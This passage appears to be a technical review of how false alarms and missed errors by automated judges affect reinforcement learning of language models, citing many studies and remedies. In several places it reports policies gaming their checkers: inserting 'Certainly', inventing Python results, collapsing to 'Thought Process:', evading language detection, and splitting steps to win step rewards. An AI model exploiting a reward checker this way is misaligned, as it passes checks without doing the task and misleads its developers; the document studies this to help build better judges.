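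| False-alarm rate | Missed-error rate | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The policy still improved when the judge rejected 70% of the policy's correct programs. The gain was only 1.4 points larger than when the judge accepted 70% of the wrong programs, and the published table doesn't show the spread across the five runs.

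Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that random errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy, as long as *J* stays above zero. The runs were too short to test the prediction about final accuracy.

They also present the 1.4-point difference as support for their theory of late training, but the theory predicts a difference in the opposite direction. It predicts that the remaining error after *t* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* if the judge raises false alarms, and faster, in proportion to 1/*t*², if it doesn't.

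Their formula for early training fits the result better. When few answers are correct, a judge whose only errors are false alarms gives out few rewards, so the rewards have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies them. At a success rate of 12.8%, the formula predicts that the model will initially learn at 52% of the error-free speed with the false alarms and 23% with the missed errors. The actual gains were 40% and 23% of the error-free gain. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation treats all problems as equally hard and assumes very large groups.

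The same formula implies that the order reverses once the policy gets more than half of its answers right. From then on, random false alarms slow learning more than equally frequent missed errors do.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models for 500 steps on sums of three to six decimal numbers, using a variant of GRPO with four answers per problem. The models became much more accurate, so the results provide a partial check.

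| Judge's random errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| 20% false alarms | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| 20% missed errors | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| 50% false alarms | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| 50% missed errors | 82.2% | 87.4% |

OLMo fits the prediction, since it lost 13.5 points from false alarms at 50% and 6.1 from missed errors, but Qwen does not, because it lost slightly more from missed errors. Random false alarms are therefore not always the less harmful mistake, at least when training has a fixed length.

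A longer run might not close the gap either. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the penalty balances the rewards. With a smaller *J*, it settles closer to the starting model, so random errors lower the final accuracy however long training continues.

In other experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey, the amount of random error a policy could tolerate varied. In one by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a set of competition problems after training with flipped rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although *J* was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses ranging from 0.2 to 30.7 points.

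Results for Qwen models need particular caution. According to the survey, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same competition problems with completely random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers still dispute why, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen the test problems. A Qwen model that does well despite a faulty judge may therefore have learned little from the verdicts. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

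Real judges' errors can also do more harm than random ones. The survey describes a study by Yan and colleagues in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a *J* of 0.62, and if the errors had been random, the policy should have improved steadily.

### Policies learn to avoid some false alarms

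A policy can't learn to avoid random false alarms. But real judges usually reject correct answers because of something specific, such as an unexpected format, and a policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection.

Egashira and colleagues trained models using a checker that rejected correct answers if they contained a common formatting code for displayed formulas. The models learned to leave the code out, and their final accuracy, 85.2% for Qwen and 93.0% for OLMo, was almost as high as with a perfect checker.

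The opposite rule rejected correct answers that lacked the code. Qwen again reached 85.1%, but OLMo reached 84.6%, about nine points below its result with a perfect checker. Egashira and colleagues conclude that patterned false alarms delay training but lead to similar final accuracy. OLMo's result under this rule does not fit that conclusion, unless training beyond 500 steps would have closed the gap.

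In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected almost all correct answers, but this false alarm rate fell quickly and accuracy rose. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language-detection software misclassify them.

Gupta and Joshi mention a milder case in which a policy learned to add an answer box because the checker looked for one. In all these cases the policy kept or improved its accuracy by changing how it wrote. The reward doesn't measure whether people can still read the output, so a developer who looks only at accuracy could miss the change.

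False alarms can also interact with missed errors. Egashira and colleagues combined the ban on English with a rule that accepted wrong answers containing the word "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the word, and its training was only delayed. OLMo's accuracy collapsed completely under the same two rules.

### What did a real checker's false alarms cost?

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied naturally occurring false alarms. They collected about 226,000 mathematics answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program, had rejected after comparing them with reference answers. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. A manual check of 200 of those found that the models were wrong about one.

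The 38.5% is a share of the program's rejections, not its false-alarm rate. The most common causes were words in an answer and differences in formatting or notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

These false alarms removed many groups of answers from training. Early in a run on 5,000 hard problems, Prime Verifier rejected all eight answers for about half of the problems, while the language models rejected all eight for only 35%. On about 15% of the problems, then, the policy had written at least one correct answer but could not learn from it.

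Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, TinyV, to re-examine each answer that Prime Verifier rejected. They compared policies trained with and without it on 5,000 problems where Prime Verifier was known to raise false alarms. The table shows accuracy without TinyV, then with it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% → 68.7% | 62.7% → 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% → 73.4% | 79.8% → 80.8% |
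| AMC | 44.6% → 43.4% | 48.2% → 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% → 32.4% | 38.0% → 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% → 54.5% | 57.2% → 60.0% |

Repairing the false alarms raised the average score by almost three points for both models. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions chosen because checkers tend to reject correct answers to them. Its average on the other three tests rose by only 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained on AMC, but only by four questions, judging from the percentages.

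The other three tests may understate the benefit, however, because Xu and colleagues scored them with Prime Verifier itself. If a policy trained with TinyV gave more correct answers in unusual forms, Prime Verifier would have marked some of them wrong. HardVerify-Math is less likely to have this problem because the team scored it with language models.

The training problems, however, were all prone to false alarms, so correcting the verdicts would probably help less on an ordinary mix of problems.

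Developers could instead leave out problems whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems with simple answers, such as plain numbers, and it scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.6% after training on hard-to-check problems with the faulty verdicts. The two training sets may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that leaving out hard-to-check problems to avoid false alarms also hurts performance.

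### Do missed errors do more harm?

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that false alarms mainly slow a policy down, while missed errors steer it towards flawed reasoning.

Their proof concerns a simpler task than training, in which a judge selects one answer from *N* attempts. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct. If the judge raises no false alarms but misses errors at rate *m*, the chance that it selects a correct answer approaches

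*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

as *N* grows. With *p* = 20% and *m* = 30%, the selected answer is correct at most about 45% of the time, however many attempts there are. A judge that raises false alarms but never misses an error has no such ceiling. With enough attempts it eventually accepts one, and that answer must be correct.

The proof considers each kind of mistake separately, while most judges make both. A judge with false-alarm rate *a* accepts only a share 1 − *a* of the correct answers, so the ceiling becomes

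*p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*m*)

In the example, a false-alarm rate of 50% would lower the ceiling from 45% to 29%. If the judge never accepts a wrong answer, false alarms only slow the search. Otherwise, they also make the selected answer less likely to be correct.

Agrawal and colleagues trained an existing PRM to score correct steps above wrong ones in the same position, and called the new model PRISM. On PRMBench, PRISM missed 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but flagged 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%. Agrawal and colleagues then used each PRM as the reward for training a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy with GRPO.

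PRISM raised three times as many false alarms as the original PRM, but the policy did better overall with PRISM. It solved 42.5% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 31.2% with the original PRM. It also did better on two of the harder tests and slightly worse on two others.

The improvement doesn't show that missed errors matter more than false alarms, because PRISM is also the better judge overall. Its *J* on PRMBench is 0.40, compared with 0.26 for the original, so we would expect an improvement even if both kinds of mistake mattered equally. A fair test would compare two PRMs with the same *J* but different mixes of mistakes.

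Both policies may have got worse during training. Gupta and Joshi's survey lists a run from *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) in which using a PRM to reward whole answers cut a policy's GSM8K accuracy from 71.11% to 31.16%. The policy trained with the original PRM in the PRISM experiment also scored 31.16%, and two of the researchers worked on both papers. If it is the same run, PRISM limited the damage but did not prevent it.

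The best evidence that missed errors can be worse than false alarms comes from Egashira and colleagues. When their checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policies learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6% for Qwen and 2.0% for OLMo. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the policies began their answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but accuracy stopped at 64.3% for Qwen and 54.3% for OLMo.

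Similar failures occur when the judge is a language model. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer.

The difference arises because a policy earns more reward both by repeating errors the judge misses and by avoiding false alarms. Training therefore tends to make missed errors more common and false alarms rarer. A judge's error rates before training aren't enough to predict how large these changes will be. In the runs where Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted approximately correct answers, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps.

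### What if the policy can't avoid the false alarms?

A policy can drop a phrase or change its formatting, but it can't make a hard problem easier for the judge. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the judges rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest problems and almost none of those to the easiest.

Detection of wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty, so *J* falls on hard problems mainly because of the extra false alarms. For mathematics problems that models solved 10% to 30% of the time, the average of the judges' accuracies on right and wrong answers levelled off at about 0.65, which corresponds to a *J* of about 0.3. On hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, the average was below 0.5, so *J* was negative.

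Rad and colleagues' analysis applies to each problem separately. It therefore predicts that a policy could improve on most problems while getting worse on those where *J* is negative. Zhou and colleagues did not train a policy, so nobody has tested this prediction with their judges.

Suppose a policy is trained on groups of eight attempts at each problem, and it solves a hard problem once in eight attempts on average. It learns nothing from the 34% of groups that contain no correct answer. If a judge rejected 49% of correct answers but missed no errors, the policy would learn nothing from 59% of groups. On an easy problem, where most of the eight answers are correct and the judge almost never rejects them, the policy would lose almost nothing. Training would therefore shift towards problems that the policy can already solve.

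The loss is more direct when developers use a judge to filter training data. With the same false-alarm rates, a filter would discard about half of the correct solutions to the hardest problems and almost none of those to the easiest. Later training on only the filtered data could not recover them.

A judge might also reject everything in an entire field. Egashira and colleagues point out that the policy would then get no useful signal in that field, so its accuracy there could at best level off. Gupta and Joshi list this among the findings on how false alarms affect training, but it is an argument rather than an experimental result. It follows from the GRPO formula, because every group in that field would have eight rewards of 0. It does not account for what the policy might learn about the field from problems in other fields.

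Unusual methods are at risk for a similar reason. Suppose three of the four correct answers in a group use a standard method and the fourth uses a valid but unusual one that the judge always rejects. The unusual answer gets an advantage of −0.77 each time, so the policy gradually stops using that method.

This may not reduce accuracy on that problem. According to Rad and colleagues' theory, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever correct approach was most common at the start, even with a perfect judge, so the unusual route would probably have disappeared anyway. The false alarms matter more if the policy usually takes the route the judge rejects, or if that route is the only one that works on some other problem.

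There is less evidence of lasting harm from false alarms than from missed errors. In training experiments, policies collapsed after they began making errors that the judge missed. *TinyV* reports a moderate loss from false alarms, mostly on problems with hard-to-check answers, but its checker compared only final answers. The figures for hard problems come from language models that read the reasoning, but no policy was trained on their verdicts. None of these experiments tested whether a policy stops using valid but unusual methods because a judge rejects them.

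### Rewards for single steps

Step-level false alarms could affect training in ways that don't show up with rewards for whole answers. When a solution earns a reward only if the judge accepts every step, a long correct solution earns it less often than a short one, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If both appear in the same groups, training favours the shorter one, even though both are correct.

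A judge that objects to missing details would instead encourage longer solutions, because each added justification could prevent an objection. Whether a strict judge makes solutions longer or shorter therefore depends on whether an extra step is more likely to prevent a false alarm or to cause one. A policy could also put several inferences into one long paragraph so that the judge has fewer separate steps to flag.

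Neither the experiments with faulty verdicts nor the PRISM experiment varied the per-step false-alarm rate while keeping the missed-error rate fixed. They also did not measure whether training with a strict judge made policies more explicit or more conventional.

A few results show more generally that policies adapt their style to a judge. In *Reward Under Attack*, as summarized in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with a PRM as the reward. When they rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from wording that the PRM scored highly. Some of that wording could have avoided false alarms, but Gupta and Joshi treat the effect as reward for surface form, which is closer to a missed error.

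Length may be harder for a policy to adjust than wording. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted every wrong answer whose length fell within a certain range, the policies exploited the rule only partly. In most settings, the checker accepted less than 30% of wrong answers throughout training, compared with nearly 100% when it accepted approximately correct answers. A policy might more easily exploit a judge that simply favors more detail, because it wouldn't have to hit a particular range.

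*VeriGate* uses step rewards only when every answer in a group has received a reward of 0. Otherwise, it trains on the verdicts for whole answers. The step rewards let the policy learn from groups that would otherwise provide no training signal, including those in which the answer checker wrongly rejected the only correct answer.

But these groups come mostly from hard problems, where many PRMs raise more false alarms. The PRM's scores are also the only signal in these groups, so no reward for a correct final answer can offset a wrongly flagged step. *VeriGate* credits each step with the rewards of the steps that follow, so a false alarm late in a solution can also count against the correct steps before it. The paper acknowledges that systematic biases in a PRM can still affect training on these problems.

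## What reduces false alarms, and what does it cost in missed errors?

Among the methods tested for both false alarms and missed errors, taking a majority vote over repeated checks has produced some of the largest cuts in false alarms while letting few additional errors through. Several more elaborate methods mainly help judges catch errors, and one makes them reject more correct steps.

### Making the judge prove the fault

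One approach is to let a judge flag a step only if it can show exactly what is wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* tested this on 21 AI-written proofs for FirstProof, a set of problems that mathematicians encountered in their own research. Eleven of the proofs were valid and 10 had fatal flaws.

The checking agent, built on GPT-5.4, splits a proof into small steps and gives each step one of three states:

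- **Open:** the agent has neither confirmed the step nor found a fault in it. Every step starts here.
- **Verified:** the agent has written the step out in detail and has a proof or a precise source for every outside result it uses.
- **Flawed:** the agent has a "flaw witness", such as a specific false statement, an invalid inference or a misapplied theorem.

If the agent can't justify a difficult step, the step stays open. If it marks a step as flawed, a confirmation round checks whether the witness refutes the step as written. Imprecise wording doesn't count as a flaw unless it changes the mathematics. If the witness doesn't refute the step, the step goes back to open.

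The agent accepts a proof only when every step is verified. It rejects the proof if the confirmation round upholds a flaw or if five attempts in a row make no progress. It can therefore reject a proof without showing a flaw, and a successful confirmation round doesn't guarantee that a correct proof will pass.

The table gives averages over three runs. A judge caught a flawed proof only if it also located a faulty step.

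| Method | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Flawed proofs missed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Judge told to be strict and read sentence by sentence | 3.67 | 2 |
| Separate check of each sentence | 2 | 1 |
| Full agent | 3 | 0 |

The agent did better only on missed errors. It missed none of the 10 flawed proofs but rejected 3 of the 11 valid ones, slightly more than the plain judge did and one more than the separate sentence checks, which also gave 18 correct verdicts out of 21. With so few proofs, the true rates are very uncertain. The agent's results are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 6% to 61% and a missed-error rate of up to 31%.

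The table can't show whether the confirmation round helped, because the separate sentence checks also had a confirmation round and required a flaw witness. They lacked only the agent's detailed record of what each step relied on. The evidence for the confirmation round comes from individual cases. In one run, the agent marked a step as flawed because a web search had found a different version of a series expansion. The objection was withdrawn in the confirmation round because a different formula elsewhere doesn't make the one in the step wrong.

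All three valid proofs that the agent rejected relied on unstated conventions. Two involved the matrix convention described at the start. The third, proof 7B, concerned a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, a type of continuous symmetry group. Specialists on this problem assume that such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them faithfully, but the general definition doesn't require this, and the agent refused to add the assumption.

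The agent verified 7B when it received the assumption and a reference solution. This is close to a direct test of whether a missing convention caused the false alarm, although the reference solution may also have helped. Adding the field's conventions to the prompt would be an easy fix if someone knows which ones the judge lacks.

The agent was also less reliable on flawed proofs than its perfect score suggests. In a further test on a shortened version of proof 7A, it rejected the faulty argument in nine of ten runs. When it correctly marked the step as flawed, it did so for the wrong reason. It objected that the claim contradicted earlier statements, but the step was part of a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to reach a contradiction.

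Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly with a much simpler method, in which it was told to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of being asked whether the proof was correct. The study's author worries that Gemini may have learned from FirstProof solutions and discussions online, and so recognised valid approaches without checking the details.

That is a reasonable concern, but the study didn't test it, and it could apply to GPT-5.4 as well. The author discarded agent runs whose logs mentioned FirstProof, but a model can use what it learned in training without any sign of it in the logs. If the Gemini result held up on unpublished proofs, a one-line prompt would produce fewer false alarms than the agent at a fraction of the cost. That would be surprising, because other prompts to look for errors have often increased false alarms.

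### Showing the judge only what a step needs

Most of a long solution is irrelevant to any one step. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had a model identify each step's premises, the earlier steps it directly depends on. The judge then checked for mathematical errors within the step and for consistency with those premises. A step that passed both checks but relied on a wrong premise counted as an "accumulation error".

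They compared this method with a judge that was given the whole solution up to that point. Llama-3.1-8B generated the solutions, and OpenAI's o1-preview provided the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the error labels in 5.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that average accuracy rose by 6 to 16 percentage points, although some models gained less and Llama-3.1-8B got worse on MATH problems. But on solutions with correct final answers, accuracy fell in 27 of 28 combinations of judge and dataset. The table shows the share of steps labelled correctly on MATH, first with the full context and then with only the premises.

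| Judge | Solutions with a correct answer | Solutions with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.6% → 91.8% | 50.9% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.8% → 90.8% | 53.2% → 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.2% → 77.9% | 55.6% → 70.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.4% → 71.9% | 50.4% → 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% → 51.0% | 46.9% → 52.2% |

Most steps in the first group are presumably correct, so GPT-4o's false-alarm rate rose from roughly 1% to 8% per step. If false alarms were independent across steps, GPT-4o would go from rejecting about 8% of correct six-step solutions to about 40%.

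Part of the gain on wrong solutions also comes from better labelling of accumulation errors, which the new method finds by tracing each step back through its premises. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13% to 45% on accumulation errors, but only from 48% to 55% on steps with an error of their own. A developer who needs only the first error would therefore benefit much less.

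An overlooked premise can make a correct step look unsupported, and GPT-4o missed about 10% of the premises on MATH. But missed premises don't explain all the extra false alarms, because Llama-3.1-70B rejected more correct steps even when it was given the right premises. On the same GSM8K solutions, it accepted 97% of correct steps with the full context, 90% with the reference premises and 89% with premises it had identified itself. The method also needs about three model calls per step instead of one.

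### Restating the proof in structured form

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* also limits what the judge sees, but first rewrites the proof so that each part states what it needs. The method has three stages:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument.
2. The model checks each block separately, assuming that the other blocks it relies on are correct.
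3. A "calibrator", the same model with another prompt, reads all the objections and decides which ones count, following instructions about how strict to be.

The calibrator can reduce false alarms by discarding objections to typos and harmless ambiguities. The rewriting could cause new false alarms if it changes the argument, so the method can also compare the new version with the original and repair any differences.

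On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini ran the whole procedure eight times and flagged a step if any run did. It caught about 90% of the wrong steps, roughly the same as a plain judge also run eight times, but flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. This is one of the few clear cases of a method reducing false alarms without missing more errors. Versions without the calibrator or the separate block checks performed worse.

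The benefit for whole proofs is less clear. The method caught more flawed proofs than the plain judge did, but its rejections were not consistently more reliable.

A second test used GPT-5.5 on 16 proofs from a later round of FirstProof. Referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. In a single run, the structured method found 66% of the errors and a plain judge found 54%. The share of flags that marked real errors was almost the same for both (77% and 76%). Only three of the proofs were correct, so the test provides almost no evidence about how often the method rejects correct work.

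The cost grows with the number of blocks and runs. For the GPT-5.5 test, the researchers saved money by rewriting each proof once and reusing that version in every run.

### Checking the check

Another approach is to review the judge's objections, as the second judge in DeepSeekMath-V2 and the code-review filter do. In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), the judge, Qwen3-32B, reviewed its own. It first checked every step of a solution, then critiqued that check for missed errors and wrongly flagged steps, and finally merged the check and the critique into a revised verdict.

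Rahman and colleagues compared this with a single check and with a majority vote over 16 independent checks of each step. They trained PRMs on the resulting labels and tested them on ProcessBench.

| How Qwen3-32B produced the labels | Model outputs per solution | Score of a PRM that gives only verdicts | Score of a PRM that also explains them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Check, critique and merge | 3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
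| Majority vote on each step | 16 | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The critique produced about half as much improvement as the vote for the first PRM and about two fifths as much for the second, using less than a fifth as many model outputs. But these scores don't show whether false alarms fell.

The researchers also labelled 788 steps without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with 89% of the majority-vote labels and 76% of those from a single check. This is more direct evidence for majority voting, but it also doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors.

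Giving Qwen3-32B the correct final answer led to a score of 66.4 for the first PRM, slightly below the 67.5 from the vote. Rahman and colleagues say that having the answer made the model mark sound steps as wrong when the solution's final answer was wrong, and flawed steps as correct when the final answer was right. The physics experiment with false reference answers showed a similar pattern.

### Taking a majority vote

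*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both error rates for majority voting over repeated checks on Hard2Verify. The paper uses voting as a baseline for steering, a method that changes a model's internal activations. Each cell shows the share of correct solutions rejected, then the share of wrong solutions in which the judge located the first error. FARE-20B is a model its developers trained for evaluation.

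| Method | Qwen3-8B (thinking mode) | FARE-20B | Computing cost relative to one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 21.4% / 18.0% | 23.8% / 28.5% | 1 |
| Majority of eight checks | 7.9% / 18.8% | 12.7% / 28.3% | About 8 |
| Steering | 23.8% / 21.5% | 19.0% / 37.3% | 1.1 to 1.3 |

Voting cut false alarms by almost two thirds for Qwen3-8B and by nearly half for FARE-20B, and the share of errors located hardly changed. One likely reason is that false alarms fall on different steps in different runs, which splits the votes against a correct solution, while the votes for it all go to "no error".

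The combined score barely reflects this improvement, rising only from 29.1 to 31.2 for Qwen3-8B. Steering scored 33.4 even though it rejected slightly more correct solutions than a single check did. A developer choosing by score alone would therefore pick the method with three times as many false alarms.

Voting doesn't always reduce false alarms. On ProcessBench, a vote over four checks lowered Qwen3-8B's false-alarm rate from 5.7% to 4.4% on GSM8K but raised it from 24.5% to 28.6% on Omni-MATH. If a judge makes the same mistaken objection in most of its checks, the vote will keep it.

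### Choosing a rule for several judges

A developer can also combine different models. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), three inexpensive open-weight models graded 1,000 olympiad proofs using reference solutions. Human experts had given 341 of the proofs at least 6 out of 7, which counted as a pass.

Grayzel treats a pass as the "positive" result, so precision is the share of proofs accepted by the judges that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of proofs passed by the experts that the judges accepted. Accepting a proof only when all three judges passed it gave a precision of 0.855 and a recall of 0.777. A majority vote gave a precision of 0.744 and a recall of 0.912. The next table shows these results as false alarms and missed errors.

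| Rule for accepting a proof | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepts | 19% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B accepts | 11% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-31B accepts | 5% | 28% |
| At least two accept | 9% | 16% |
| All three accept | 22% | 7% |

Unanimity rejected 46 more correct proofs than a majority vote did, but accepted 62 fewer flawed ones. The better rule depends on whether a developer cares more about avoiding bad proofs or keeping good ones. Unanimity still missed 7% of errors, far more than the 0.5% it would have missed with independent judges, as earlier results on correlated judges would suggest.

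The three judges together cost $1.73 per 200 proofs, compared with $32.45 for Claude Opus 4.7. On a sample of 200 proofs, their majority vote agreed with the experts' pass or fail decisions exactly as often as Opus did.

The same choice between the rules held for a second set of proofs, but the error rates were different. On the 435 proofs from Ma and colleagues' study, a majority vote rejected 18% of the correct proofs, and requiring every judge to accept a proof rejected 41%. Much of the increase came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rejected 39% on its own.

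Some of these false alarms are disagreements about marking standards. When GPT-5.5 re-marked 15 of the correct proofs that the unanimity rule had rejected in the main test, it agreed with the judges on 8 and with the experts on 7. Its decisions often depended on one technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. But GPT-5.5 may share the other models' tendencies, so its agreement with them doesn't show that the experts were wrong.

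### Changing the judge's internal activations

Steering, the third method in the Hard2Verify table, changes the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. Zhou and colleagues noticed that in many of its mistaken checks, Qwen3-8B seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached. In one case, it rejected a correct step about a 4-by-5-yard rectangle over which side was the length. They suspected that the model already leaned towards accepting or rejecting a step at the blank line before its check of that step.

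To find this signal, they had the judge check 500 faulty solutions 16 times each and kept the solutions on which it sometimes caught the error and sometimes accepted everything. They used the average difference between the judge's activations before correct rejections and before wrong acceptances as a "strict" direction. They found a "lenient" direction in the same way, using 500 correct solutions.

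Adding the strict or lenient direction to the judge's activations at each blank line changed its verdicts. At the best settings on MATH, the strict direction reduced wrong acceptances by 33.3% and the lenient direction reduced wrong rejections by 56.5%, but each tended to make the opposite mistake more common. The results support the idea that some objections are partly rationalisations, since a change made before the judge discusses a step can alter its verdict. But the change also affects the judge's later reasoning, so the verdict isn't necessarily fixed in advance.

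The final method, VerifySteer, is designed to avoid this trade-off. A small classifier first estimates from the activations whether the whole solution is correct. The method then steers towards strictness if the solution looks wrong, towards leniency if it looks right, and not at all if the estimate is uncertain. It also skips any blank line where the activations already point in the chosen direction.

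Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce missed errors, and VerifySteer helped most with those. With it, Qwen3-8B located 2 to 6 percentage points more of the errors in each of the four parts of ProcessBench. The model's false-alarm rate changed little, falling from 15.0% to 13.1% on MATH but rising from 22.1% to 23.3% on OlympiadBench.

With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, VerifySteer reduced false alarms on MATH only relative to a prompt telling the model to be more critical. The model rejected 15.8% of correct solutions with a basic prompt and 41.6% with the critical one. Adding VerifySteer to the critical prompt lowered the rate to 30.8%, still almost twice the rate with the basic prompt. The share of errors located rose from 14.5% with the basic prompt to 18.0% with the critical prompt, and to 21.5% with steering added. The basic prompt is still the better choice for a developer worried about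 false alarms.

VerifySteer uses little extra computing power, but it needs access to the model's internal activations, which the makers of closed models do not usually provide. The researchers also used about 11,000 labelled solutions to build it. The classifier could also cause false alarms, because the judge would become stricter if a correct but unusual solution were misclassified as wrong.

### Measuring a judge before use

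Error rates depend on the judge, its prompt and the solutions it checks, so published figures are a poor substitute for a test on the actual task. Benchmarks also go out of date. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the reasoning models it tested scored above 90 when asked only whether a ProcessBench solution contained an error. The paper suggests that the older models that wrote those solutions made more elementary mistakes than newer models do.

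A developer could measure a judge as follows:

1. **Collect solutions from the current policy.** Experts should label them until there are a few hundred fully correct ones and a similar number with errors. A correct final answer isn't enough, and neither the judge nor a similar model should choose which solutions count as correct. To make long chains easier for experts to check, Wu and colleagues first had a model reduce them to the steps that led to the answer. Rates measured on such summaries may not apply to the full chains.

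2. **Group the problems by difficulty.** The policy's success rate on each problem is a convenient measure. An average over all problems could hide a high false-alarm rate on the hardest ones.

3. **Run the judge exactly as it will be used.** The prompt, threshold, number of votes and any reference answer should all be the same. Unreadable outputs need their own count, because they are not objections.

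4. **Calculate both error rates for each group.** Small samples give only rough estimates. If a judge rejects 5 of 100 correct solutions, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. With 15 of 300, the range narrows to about 3% to 8%.

5. **Have experts read a random sample of the objections.** An objection should be true, concern the flagged step and show that it is wrong. The way objections fail can point to a remedy. Missing conventions can go into the prompt, and a vote may remove mistakes that vary from run to run. If the judge keeps making the same false claim, a different judge may be needed. Wu and colleagues mostly sent experts the cases on which their judge disagreed with itself. This is an efficient way to collect training data, but it would give a distorted error rate and could miss objections on which the judge is consistently wrong.

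6. **Repeat the test as the policy changes.** When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a policy partly for the share of steps marked correct, it learned to split simple operations into many steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39. Under a different step reward, the policy put whole solutions into a single step. Error rates measured on the policy's earlier solutions may not hold for either style.
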